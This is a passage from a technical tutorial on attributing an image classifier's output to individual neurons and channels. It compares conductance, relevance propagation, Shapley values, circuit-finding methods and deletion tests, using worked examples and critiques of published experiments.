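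Multiplying α by the channel's total activation fixes this, but in earlier layers the result can still differ from gradient times activation. For example, if a channel has two positions, with gradients of 1 and −1 and activations of 5 and 0, α and the product are both 0, but summing gradient times activation over the positions gives 5.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Saturation and overshooting both arise because a single gradient describes the network only very close to the image. Two related scores, internal influence and conductance, use many gradients instead. They start from a baseline image, usually black, and gradually blend it into the photograph. If *x′* is the baseline and *x* the photograph, each blend is *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*), where α is now the blending fraction, from 0 to 1.

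Internal influence is the average of ∂F/∂y over these blends. Leino and colleagues proposed it in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), and Dhamdhere and colleagues restate it as

internal influence = ∫ (∂F/∂y) dα.

If y rises steadily from 0 to 2 in the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so internal influence is 0.5. The nonzero value shows that the neuron matters, but internal influence measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron and doesn't account for how far the activation moved. In the last hidden layer, it reduces to the neuron's weight and ranks neurons identically for every image, as Grad-CAM's α does. Rescaling a neuron also changes its internal influence.

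The sign can also be wrong. A neuron might have an activation of 3 for the black image and 1 for the photograph, with a constant gradient of 0.5. Its internal influence is +0.5, but the change in its activation lowered the output by 1.

Conductance includes the missing movement. Dhamdhere and colleagues built it on integrated gradients, a method for crediting an output to pixels, and defined it as

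conductance of y = Σ*ᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) ∫ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂*xᵢ*) dα.

The sum runs over every pixel value *i*. Each term combines how much the pixel changes between the two images, how strongly the pixel affects the neuron, and how strongly the neuron affects the output. A channel's conductance is the total over its positions.

The main attraction of conductance is completeness, which means that the conductances in a layer add up to F(*x*) − F(*x′*), the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. This follows from the chain rule, since a pixel's effect on the output is the sum of its effects through each neuron in the layer. Completeness holds only if every path from the input to the output passes through that layer. In ResNets and transformers, skip connections bypass some layers, so the hidden elements of a transformer's MLP account for only part of the difference.

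The original formula for conductance takes a lot of computation because it requires calculating the effect of every pixel value on every neuron, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that their implementation scaled poorly, so they limited an experiment to 100 images.

Shrikumar and colleagues removed the pixels from the formula. Along the path, pixel value *i* changes at the constant rate *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*. Multiplying this rate by ∂y/∂*xᵢ* and adding up over all the pixels gives, again by the chain rule, the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes as the image fades in. The formula becomes

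conductance of y = ∫ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα.

This is the same quantity, and only the order of the calculation is different. They call it neuron integrated gradients and compute it in *n* steps:

1. Create *n* evenly spaced blends that end with the photograph.
2. For each blend, run the network forwards to get the neurons' activations and backwards to get the gradients.
3. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous blend, starting from the baseline image.
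4. Add up the products over the *n* steps.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, which cover every neuron in the layer. In the saturation example, five steps take y through 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and y changes by 0.4 each time, so the score is 0.8. With 25 steps the score is 0.96, and the exact answer is 1. Completeness gives a practical check on the number of steps. If nothing bypasses the layer, a large gap between the layer's total and F(*x*) − F(*x′*) is a sign of too few steps.

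Adding more steps cannot correct an unsuitable baseline. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer responds to dark areas and has a weight of 0.5 to the "dog" logit. Its activation is 5 for both a black baseline image and a photograph of a black dog. In this layer, conductance is the weight times the change in activation, so the neuron scores 0, while weight times activation gives it 2.5. A grey or blurred baseline would give a different conductance. The blends of baseline and photograph are also not in the training data, and the network's gradients on them may have little to do with how it processes ordinary photographs.

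Completeness doesn't make the division of credit unique either. If either of two neurons would be enough on its own, the same total can be split between them in different ways. Shapley values, which average a neuron's effect over different combinations of the other neurons, can split it differently from conductance.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no baseline image. It starts with the target logit and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. If a neuron *j* has received the relevance *Rⱼ*, the share that goes to neuron *i* in the layer before is

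*R* (from *j* to *i*) = (*zᵢⱼ* / *zⱼ*) × *Rⱼ*,

where *zᵢⱼ* is the activation of *i* times its weight to *j*, and *zⱼ* is the sum of these products over all the neurons that feed into *j*. The relevance of *i* is the total of what it receives from the layer above.

In the example, D has an activation of 6.0 and a relevance of 4.2. Suppose its activation came from three neurons, with the ear neuron supplying 3, the eye neuron 4 and the stripe neuron −1. The ear neuron then gets 3/6 of 4.2, which is 2.1, the eye neuron gets 2.8 and the stripe neuron gets −0.7. These shares add up to 4.2, so the total relevance stays the same as it is passed down, apart from any part that belongs to the biases.

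The plain rule is unstable when large positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If two neurons supply 5 and −4.9, their total is 0.1, and their shares are 50 and −49 times the relevance of the neuron above. Practitioners therefore modify the rule, and their choice of modification affects the ranking. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the divisor. Another common rule counts only the positive inputs, which would give the ear neuron 1.8, the eye neuron 2.4 and the stripe neuron 0.

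In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues use the positive rule for most convolutional layers and the epsilon rule for the fully connected ones. They note that the epsilon rule gives results much like gradient times activation in ReLU networks, and that these results can be noisy in very deep models. LRP can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function but are written down differently, so practitioners usually merge certain layers into their neighbours first.

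LRP doesn't solve the saturation problem. In F = 1 − ReLU(1 − y) at y = 2, the inhibited neuron outputs zero, so it receives no relevance and can pass none on to y. All the relevance goes to the bias. The table compares the scores on this example and on the last hidden layer of the invented classifier. All the scores require a target output.

| Score | Also requires | Order in the last hidden layer | Score of y when saturated |
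|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | Gradients at the image | D, B, A, C, E | 0 |
| Grad-CAM channel weight | Gradients at the image | B, D, E, C, A | 0 |
| Internal influence | Gradients along a path, baseline image | B, D, E, C, A | 0.5 |
| Conductance, or neuron integrated gradients | Gradients along a path, baseline image | Depends on the baseline | 1 |
| LRP | A propagation rule for each type of layer | D, B, A, C, E | 0 |

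Summing ordinary LRP relevance over each feature map is enough to rank channels. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP by Achtibat and colleagues, shows where in the image a channel's relevance comes from. It keeps the relevance of the chosen channel, sets that of the other channels in the layer to zero and continues the backward pass to the pixels. This produces a separate heatmap for each channel.

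One example is a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. An ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The top-ranked channel was for a dotted texture, and its heatmap covered the torso. Channels for red spots and black eyes also ranked highly, and their heatmaps highlighted the head. An ordinary heatmap can also misrepresent how much each channel matters. In a photograph of a dog, the fur had more total relevance than the eye, but the eye stood out in the heatmap because its relevance was concentrated in far fewer pixels.

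Relevance also distinguishes between channels that respond to similar features. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels in the convolutional network VGG-16 that respond to buttons or keys. When the target was "remote control", two channels for round buttons received positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. When the target was "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. A ranking by activation would have placed all these channels high in both cases.

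### What the early experiments found

The first attempts to rank neurons by contribution often used activation as a stand-in. In *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE*, Konam, Quah and colleagues (2017) measured a neuron's importance to the classification by summing either its activations or its outgoing weights. They tested the rankings on 360 photographs of polar bears, dogs and people by locating the image patches corresponding to the top-ranked neurons. With summed activations, 93% of the patches fell on the animal or person.

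*Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (Lengerich, Konam et al., 2017) ranks neurons by how closely their activations correlate with the output across 50 noisy copies of the image. This comes closer to measuring contribution, and it needs neither gradients nor a baseline image. But correlation doesn't measure the size of a neuron's effect, and a neuron can correlate with the output without influencing it if both respond to the same pixels.

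Their results also cast doubt on using patch location to test a ranking. When they ranked neurons by correlation, 93% of the top patches on five photographs of people contained part of the person. The figure was 92% for summed activations and 94% for summed weights, which don't depend on the image. Since a ranking can score this well without using the photograph, patch location is little evidence of which neurons mattered to that photograph.

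Dhamdhere and colleagues used a more demanding test in the removal experiment described earlier. They compared the fall in the logit with activation and with three contribution scores, using the top ten filters for each of the 100 images. They ran a similar test on a small network that classifies sentences as positive or negative.

In another experiment, they averaged the scores over the training images of a class, kept only the top filters and trained a linear classifier on them to tell five ImageNet classes apart. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The accuracies below combine four such tasks.

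| Score | Correlation with removal, images | Correlation with removal, sentences | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation agreed best with the removals, ahead of conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this lead partly an artefact, because removing one filter while leaving the others in place is close to measuring a gradient. The agreement is good evidence that the score predicts the effect of removing a single filter, but weaker evidence that it divides the logit fairly among all the filters.

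Another limitation is that the four correlations may not cover the same filters, since the description suggests that each score was tested on its own top ten. Dhamdhere and colleagues trace the negative correlation for internal influence on sentences to the two scaling terms that this score leaves out, one of which had mostly negative values in the sentence network.

They also removed the highest-ranked filters one at a time until the prediction changed. When filters were ranked by conductance, this took 3.7 removals on average. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. Conductance therefore identified filters that the prediction depended on, even though it came second in the correlation test.

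Conductance's advantage in the classifier experiment is clearest with only five filters. With 20, conductance leads gradient times activation by about three percentage points on roughly 400 test images across the four tasks, a gap close to what chance could produce. The experiment also tests whole classes, and the filters that identify a class in general may not be the ones that determined the network's output for a particular photograph.

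Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked filters from nine layers together, although the conductances in each layer add up to the same total. An early filter and the later filter that passes on its signal can both receive credit for the same evidence. Filter scores can be compared within a layer, but adding them across layers counts that evidence twice.

Shrikumar and colleagues found less difference between the simple and the elaborate scores. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they reset a tenth of the neurons in a layer to their activations for a black image. They then compared the change in the output with the change that each score predicted. In both convolutional layers, neuron integrated gradients had nearly the same average error as a single gradient multiplied by the difference from the black image. Neuron integrated gradients took 564 seconds with ten steps, while the single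 gradient took 14 seconds.

A third method, DeepLIFT, took about 15 seconds and did better than both. It compares each activation with its value for a reference image and uses fixed rules to pass the differences back through the network. With its default rules, its error was about 8% lower than that of neuron integrated gradients in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. Like LRP, it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Shrikumar and colleagues caution that a single gradient may not do as well in other networks, where saturation may be worse. The black baseline also suits this digit classifier unusually well because its images have black backgrounds.

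Contributions can differ even between two confident predictions of the same class. In *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness*, Wu, Michel and Briot (2019) describe an Inception network that classified a photograph of an orange as a matchstick with a probability of 0.991, and a real matchstick correctly with 0.999. Many channels each contributed a little to the wrong prediction, whereas a few channels contributed most to the correct one. One channel had an average conductance of 1.62 when the network correctly predicted "matchstick" and 0.25 when it did so wrongly.

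One of the leading channels for "bison" was an exception to this pattern, with a slightly higher average conductance in wrong predictions than in correct ones. Even so, Wu and colleagues trained a second network to detect errors from the conductances in the last convolutional layer. It scored 0.941 on one set of ImageNet classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Conductances therefore carry information about how the network reached a prediction, though a detector could use such patterns even if the individual conductances were inaccurate.

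### Average activation and average relevance

Achtibat and colleagues report a correlation of 0.111 between average activation and average relevance across the neurons of one channel in an intermediate layer of a ResNet, where "neuron" means a single position in the feature map. This shows that the positions with the highest average activation are not generally those with the highest average relevance. Because the comparison covers only one channel, it can't show how far a ranking of channels by activation would differ from one by relevance.

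The description doesn't name the layer, the model or the images. The only ResNet the paper lists is a ResNet34 that Achtibat and colleagues adapted to recognise 200 bird species, so the figure may come from that network. For one strongly active neuron, they found a correlation of 0.547 between activation and relevance across images. Images that activate this neuron strongly therefore tend to make it relevant too, but there are many exceptions.

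One channel in VGG-16 responds to cars and to coarse patterns such as reptile scales. The image that activated it most was a photograph of an ambulance, but on that image it ranked only 27th in its layer by relevance, with 0.8% of the layer's total. On a photograph of an alligator, it ranked second, with 5.1%. For this channel, the strongest activation was a poor sign of importance to the prediction, though one channel can't show how common this is. Melander and colleagues' finding that contributions are concentrated in fewer channels than activations is consistent with this and covers far more images.

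### Contributions in CLIP and transformers

Later work has returned to exact sums, in networks whose output is not a list of class scores. CLIP is trained to match images with captions. To classify an image, it turns the image and each class name into vectors, then chooses the class whose vector points in the direction most similar to the image's. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied versions of CLIP that process images with a ResNet. These ResNets end in an attention layer instead of a plain average. The layer has several parallel parts, called heads, each of which weights the positions of the feature maps differently.

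For each neuron, head and position, the contribution to the image vector is the head's attention to that position, times the neuron's activation there, times a fixed vector of weights. These terms sum to the image vector. A neuron's contribution is therefore a vector, and ranking neurons requires reducing it to one number. Its component along the "dog" vector measures how much the neuron supports "dog". Its length measures how much the neuron moves the output in any direction, but a long vector at right angles to "dog" doesn't affect that class. Bu and Gandelsman mostly use length, which requires no target class but doesn't distinguish support from opposition.

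They found that a neuron's effect depends on which head transmits it, which a single score per neuron doesn't show. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its combination with a certain head contributed most to images of clothing with butterflies on it. When they replaced each neuron's contributions with their projection onto a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Accuracy did not fall when they did this for each combination of neuron and head.

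The contributions were also concentrated. Bu and Gandelsman kept the 20% of neuron-head combinations with the largest contributions and replaced the rest with their averages, which reduced accuracy by only about 5%. They kept the same combinations for every image, so the result describes the network as a whole. The combinations that contribute most to a single photograph could be different.

The sum works only for the last layer. In a ResNet, a ReLU follows each point where a skip connection rejoins the main path, so the contributions of earlier layers don't simply add up. Vision transformers have no such ReLU. Each block adds its result to a running total, so researchers can separate the blocks' contributions. But a neuron in an early block also affects the output through later blocks, and a score that counts only its direct addition to the total leaves out this effect. Bu and Gandelsman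 describe earlier work on transformer versions of CLIP that measured such indirect effects separately.

Attention causes a similar gap even in the last layer, because the sum treats the attention weights as fixed although they depend on the neurons' activations. In the ResNet version of CLIP, one position at the end of the sequence attracts an extremely large share of the attention. Bu and Gandelsman set neurons to zero one at a time and found fewer than 18 that strongly affected this share. Such neurons can change how much every other neuron contributes, but their own terms in the sum don't include that effect.

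## Finding sets of neurons that act together

The methods described so far score each neuron separately, which works when the output is a plain sum but can fail when neurons interact. Suppose an output equals max(p, q), where p and q are the activations of two neurons and both are 1. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. A ranking based on single removals would put both neurons at the bottom, although the output depends entirely on them.

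If the output is p × q instead, removing either neuron reduces it from 1 to 0. Each neuron then seems responsible for the whole output, and the two scores add up to 2. Gradient times activation has the same problem because it also gives each neuron a score of 1.

A set of neurons is sufficient if removing all other neurons preserves the output, and necessary if removing the set itself does not. If two neurons p and q produce the output max(p, q), either one is sufficient, but only the pair is necessary. If the output is p × q, each neuron is necessary, but only the pair is sufficient.

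### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a reward among players who earned it together. For neurons, the method starts with all of them removed and restores them one at a time, crediting each neuron with the change in the output when it returns. A neuron's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

| Order of restoring | max(p, q): credit to p | max(p, q): credit to q | p × q: credit to p | p × q: credit to q |
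|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, then q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| q, then p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

For *n* neurons, the same average can be written as

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *v*(*S*) is the output when only the neurons in *S* are present, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out neuron *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in *S* come before *i*. With two neurons, it is ½ for both possible sets, so the value of p in max(p, q) is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

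The Shapley value is the only division of credit that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, a neuron that never changes the output gets 0, interchangeable neurons get equal credit, and a neuron's credit for the sum of two outputs is the sum of its credits for each. When the output is a weighted sum of activations, as in the five-neuron example, each neuron's Shapley value is its weight times its activation.

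But both neurons get ½ in both cases, so we can't tell from the values whether they replace each other or depend on each other.

Exact values also can't be computed for a real layer. A layer with 512 channels has 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) sets of channels, and each set needs its own run of the later layers. The usual solution is to sample random orders of the channels. One order takes about 512 runs, so 1,000 orders take about half a million runs for one image. The error of each estimate is then about 3% (1/√1000) of the standard deviation of that channel's credits across orders, which may still be too large to separate channels with similar values.

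In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) reduced this computation in two ways. They stopped calculating credits where so few filters were present that the network no longer worked. They also kept upper and lower bounds on each filter's value and continued sampling only the filters whose bounds left it unclear whether they belonged in the top 100. On a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, while the version with bounds took fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

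They then scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional network, by their effect on its accuracy. To remove a filter, they replaced its output with its mean output. Removing the top 10 filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

These values describe a dataset, but the same procedure works for one image, with the image's logit in place of accuracy. A filter's value for average accuracy is the average of its values for the individual images, so it can be near zero even if the filter matters a lot to one image.

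### Small sets that preserve the response

Another approach searches for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the network's response to an image. Each neuron gets a mask value of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), and the search minimises the difference between the original and masked outputs, with a limit on the number of neurons kept. Trying every set is impractical, since a layer of 512 channels has roughly 10⁷⁰ sets of 50. Methods therefore let the mask values vary between 0 and 1 and adjust them by gradient descent.

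In an early method of this kind, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi learned a mask over the channels of one layer for a single image. Earlier masks, which covered pixels, used a penalty to keep the selection small. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that fixing the size of the mask removes the need to choose a weight for this penalty. Fong and colleagues fix the size by sorting the mask values, which start at ½, and training them towards a list of zeros and ones that has the desired number of ones.

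The masks that Fong and colleagues show for 42 photographs keep between 1 and 100 channels, and at least 17 keep only one. The other channels may still have had an effect. A mask also removes channels that lower the class's score, and without those, a single channel that raises it may be enough.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) found a more serious problem in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. A set of neurons can preserve the response without carrying the information that originally produced it. Suppose the output is r + s, where neuron r has an activation of 1 and neuron s = ReLU(1 − r). On this image s is 0, so the output is 1. If a search removes r, s becomes 1 and the output is still 1. The set containing only s therefore preserves the output, although s was inactive when the full network processed the image.

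To show that this failure can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues designed a search to cause it. The search repeatedly removed the active neuron with the smallest absolute value of gradient times activation, and left silent neurons in place. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of those had originally been silent.

A search designed to fail shows only that the objective permits such sets. But the paper also tested an existing method, distillation guided routing, which multiplies each activation by an adjustable gate and penalises large gates. When the gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been silent. Random starting gates took the selection further from the neurons that were active on the image, so the result depends on the starting values.

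An alternative is to score every neuron by its contribution and keep the highest-scoring ones. One version uses the absolute value of the neuron's gradient times its activation. The other scales a layer's activations from zero to their actual values in 50 steps and averages the gradients, whereas conductance blends a baseline image into the photograph. A neuron with zero activation scores 0 in both versions, so any cut-off above zero excludes it.

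The absence of silent neurons follows from the formulas, so it is not independent evidence that the selection is right. A better test restricted the network to 2% of its neurons and generated an image that maximised its response. The example is persuasive, though it uses only one photograph, of figs. The sets chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, while those found by pruning produced something like noise, except when the gates started at 1.

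The gradual scaling approximates the Shapley value and can miss redundancy. For max(p, q) with p = 1 and q = 0.99, p stays larger than q throughout the scaling, so p gets a score of 1 and q gets 0. Their exact Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495. A set chosen this way could leave out a neuron that can almost replace the one it includes.

### Minimal sets by delta debugging

Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, borrow a search procedure from software testing. Delta debugging takes an input that crashes a program and removes pieces until only those needed for the crash remain. DD-CAM applies it to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, with the network's prediction in place of the crash:

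1. Record the predicted class and begin with all the feature maps.
2. Divide the current set into two groups.
3. Set one group to zero and run the rest of the network. If the predicted class stays the same, discard the group and return to step 2 with the others.
4. If neither group can go, divide the set into smaller groups and try again.
5. Stop when setting any single remaining map to zero changes the prediction.

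Suppose there are eight maps and the prediction requires only maps 2 and 4. Removing maps 1 to 4 changes the prediction, but removing maps 5 to 8 does not, so the search discards 5 to 8. Removing either half of the remaining four also changes the prediction, so the search tests those maps one at a time. It discards map 1, then map 3, and stops with maps 2 and 4.

The result is sufficient and 1-minimal, meaning that every map in it is necessary as long as the maps outside it stay at zero. It need not be the smallest sufficient set, and there may be others. In the five-neuron example, if "dog" and "wolf" are the only classes, keeping only neuron B gives logits of 3.6 for "dog" and 3.4 for "wolf", while keeping only D gives 4.2 for "dog" and 1.8 for "wolf". Both {B} and {D} preserve the prediction, and the order of testing decides which one the search returns. Preserving the class is also a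 weak requirement, since {B} meets it even though the "dog" logit falls from 8.61 to 3.6.

For *M* maps, the search takes on the order of *M* log *M* tests in favourable cases and *M*² in the worst case, or about 4,600 and 262,000 for 512 maps. For networks whose logits are plain sums over the last feature maps, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each map once. The result isn't always 1-minimal, although they state that it is. Suppose three maps add 1.5, 2 and −2.5 to the gap between "dog" and "wolf", which makes the gap 1. Removing either of the first two maps would change the prediction, so the shortcut keeps both. It then removes the third, which raises the gap to 3.5. The first map is now unnecessary, because the second alone gives a gap of 2, but the shortcut doesn't test it again.

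DD-CAM also ranks the maps within the final set by how much the logit drops when each is set to zero. Khadka and colleagues use these drops as weights to draw a heatmap, and most of their evidence concerns the heatmaps, so it only indirectly supports the choice of maps. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the heatmaps did better than those of seven other methods in 15 of 18 comparisons. On 1,000 chest X-rays, their average overlap with the regions radiologists marked was 0.263 (1 is a perfect match), against 0.181 for the next best method. In vision transformers, DD-CAM selects image patches instead of hidden elements, so it doesn't rank neurons there.

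### Paths through a vision transformer

A set confined to one layer leaves out how neurons in different layers work together. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for a path made up of one MLP hidden element from each layer. A transformer with 12 layers and 3,072 hidden elements per layer has about 7 × 10⁴¹ such paths, so they build one step by step:

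1. Score every neuron in the first layer and keep the best.
2. Add each neuron of the next layer to the path in turn, and score the extended path.
3. Keep the neuron that gives the highest score, and continue to the last layer.

This search requires 36,864 scores, but an early choice can rule out a better path. To score a path, the researchers scale all its neurons together from zero to their actual activations in 20 steps, computing the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to each neuron at each step. The joint attribution score is the sum of the neurons' activations multiplied by the sum of their average gradients over the 20 steps.

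The formula multiplies the sum of the neurons' activations by the sum of their gradients, so each neuron's activation is multiplied by the other neurons' gradients as well as its own. Suppose the output equals one neuron's activation, which is 1, and a second neuron has an activation of 5 but a gradient of 0 because it has no effect on the output. Adding the second neuron raises the score from 1 to (1 + 5) × (1 + 0) = 6, although the output still changes by only 1 when both neurons are set to zero. The published average of 1.0086 for one model's paths is consistent with this problem, since a probability can't change by more than 1.

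For each image in ImageNet's validation set, Wang and colleagues set the neurons on its path to zero and measured the change in accuracy. These removal experiments don't depend on the score being a true share of the output. They compared their paths with the most active neuron in each layer and with influence patterns, an earlier method that follows gradients from layer to layer. MAE-B-16 has almost the same structure as ViT-B-16 but different initial training.

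| Neurons set to zero | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active in each layer | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Influence pattern | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Neuron path | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |

The values are percentage points. Removing the most active neurons made almost no difference in three of the four models, which is further evidence against ranking by raw activation. Removing the neuron paths had a larger effect, but ViT-B-16 fell by only 2.4 points, so most of its predictions stayed the same. Doubling the activations on the paths raised accuracy by 2.0 to 7.3 points, but this gain is hard to interpret because the search had used the correct label to choose neurons that favoured it.

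Wang and colleagues also tested keeping only five neurons per layer for each class and setting all the other hidden elements to zero. Accuracy was 54.1% when they kept neurons from the paths and 53.2% when they kept the most active neurons. The two selections preserved predictions almost equally well, even though removing them had very different effects.

### Circuits for the concepts in one image

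A circuit is a group of components together with the connections between them. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, find several circuits for one image, each meant to represent one visual concept. Their starting point is a ranking by relative activation:

1. Select the neurons whose activation for the image is in their top 1% over a dataset. Each becomes the root of a circuit.
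2. Set the root to zero and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls.
3. Connect the root to the neurons with unusually large falls, provided that they also share enough of the root's most activating images.
4. Repeat from each newly connected neuron until there are no more connections.

Step 3 includes the second condition because one neuron can influence another without the two responding to similar things. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the procedure found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including one each for the sky, flags and a clock. The procedure needs no target class, so it can find background features that a ranking by contribution to the "scoreboard" logit might leave out.

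To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed every neuron in them for 100 ImageNet photographs. In ResNet-50, the average logit fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of random neurons reduced it to 15.66, and removing neurons from outside the circuits reduced it to 16.12. The difference was smaller in MobileNetV3, where the logit fell from 17.34 to 12.95 without the circuits and to 15.01 without random neurons.

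The circuits clearly matter to the output, but the comparison with random neurons favours them. The circuits' roots are strongly active by design, while many random neurons may be barely active, so removing random neurons takes away less. Random neurons with similar activations would be a stricter control. Kwon and colleagues also present the small effect of removing neurons outside the circuits as evidence that the circuits are faithful. That test leaves most of the network running, so it doesn't show that the circuits would be sufficient on their own.

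Step 2 removes one neuron at a time, so the search has the same problem as with max(p, q). If either of two neurons can activate a third, removing only one has no effect, and the circuit may leave out both connections. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that testing every combination would take too much computation. They also note that one concept may be spread over several circuits.

### Connections instead of neurons

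*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) finds a circuit of connections among the attention heads and whole MLP blocks of a vision transformer. It uses 128 images of a class and a second version of each image in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. The method, Vi-CD, takes one connection at a time and replaces its value with the value from the version without the object. If the class logit hardly changes, Vi-CD leaves the connection out of the circuit.

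In the transformer ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all the accuracy on their class, so they are sufficient for the class as a whole but may not be sufficient for every image in it. They also don't provide a ranking of individual neurons, because each MLP block counts as a single component.

The most relevant result for neuron rankings is that repeated searches for the same class can find different circuits. When Żukowska and colleagues searched with different samples of images, the circuits had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 75 to 89. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network, where several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Some of the variation could also come from the samples.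 Certified Circuits, another 2026 method, addresses this instability for neurons.

### Which sets are sufficient, necessary or unique

The table compares what each method establishes about the set it returns.

| Method | What it selects | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Unique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Nothing (it scores every neuron) | Not guaranteed for the top neurons | Not guaranteed for the top neurons | The exact values are unique, but the cut-off is a choice |
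| Learned channel masks | Channels in one layer | Yes, if the masked response is close enough | No | No |
| Pruning | Neurons across the network | Yes, if the masked response is close enough | No | No |
| Khakzar and colleagues' contributions | Neurons across the network | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes for a given score and cut-off, apart from ties |
| DD-CAM | Feature maps, or patches in transformers | Yes, for the predicted class | Each member is, but only within the set | No |
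| Neuron paths | One hidden element per layer | Not guaranteed | Tested by removal, but not guaranteed | No |
| Granular Concept Circuits | Neurons and their connections | Not tested | Tested by removal, but not guaranteed | Depends on the thresholds and the dataset |
| Vi-CD | Connections between heads and MLP blocks | Yes, for a class | No | No |

A neuron's absence from a sufficient set is therefore weak evidence that it didn't matter, since another set might include it. Researchers can check by repeating the search with the neurons in different orders and counting how often each one appears. In the "dog" and "wolf" example, B and D would each appear in some runs but not others, showing that either can support the prediction without the other.

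## Testing a ranking by removing neurons

If a ranking identifies the neurons that an output depends on, changing the top-ranked neurons should change that output more than changing others would. The deletion test checks this for a single image:

1. Rank the neurons in a layer and choose a target output, such as the "dog" logit.
2. Replace the first neuron's activation with a baseline value, such as zero, then run the rest of the network and record the output.
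3. Replace the second neuron's activation too, keeping the first at its baseline value, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the output against the number of neurons removed.

If the ranking is good, the output falls steeply over the first few removals. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which amounts to its average height, and a smaller area is better. The insertion test instead starts with every neuron in the layer at its baseline value and restores the original activations in ranked order, so a larger area is better.

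The table shows the "dog" logit in the five-neuron example as neurons are set to zero in three different orders.

| Neurons set to zero | By contribution (D, B, A, C, E) | By min-max score (E, C, A, B, D) | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.61 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| 1 | 4.41 | 8.55 | 6.89 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 8.25 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 7.80 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 4.20 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
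| Average height of the curve | 1.99 | 6.62 | 4.31 |

The min-max order does worse than chance here because it happens to be the exact reverse of the order by contribution.

In this layer the insertion test adds no information, because a neuron contributes the same amount whether it is removed first or last. In deeper layers the two tests can disagree, because deletion checks whether the top neurons are necessary and insertion checks whether they are sufficient. If two neurons are interchangeable, such as those in max(p, q), deleting the first changes nothing, but restoring it alone brings back the whole output.

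Areas under the curve are comparable only between rankings that treat negative contributions the same way. Suppose three neurons contribute 5, 1 and −2 to the logit, for a total of 4. Deleting them from the most positive to the most negative takes the logit from 4 to −1, then −2, then 0. If the ranking uses absolute values, the −2 neuron comes second, and the logit goes from 4 to −1, then 1, then 0. The second ranking gets a larger, and therefore worse, area even though both rankings are based on the same contributions.

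### Random sets and matched sets

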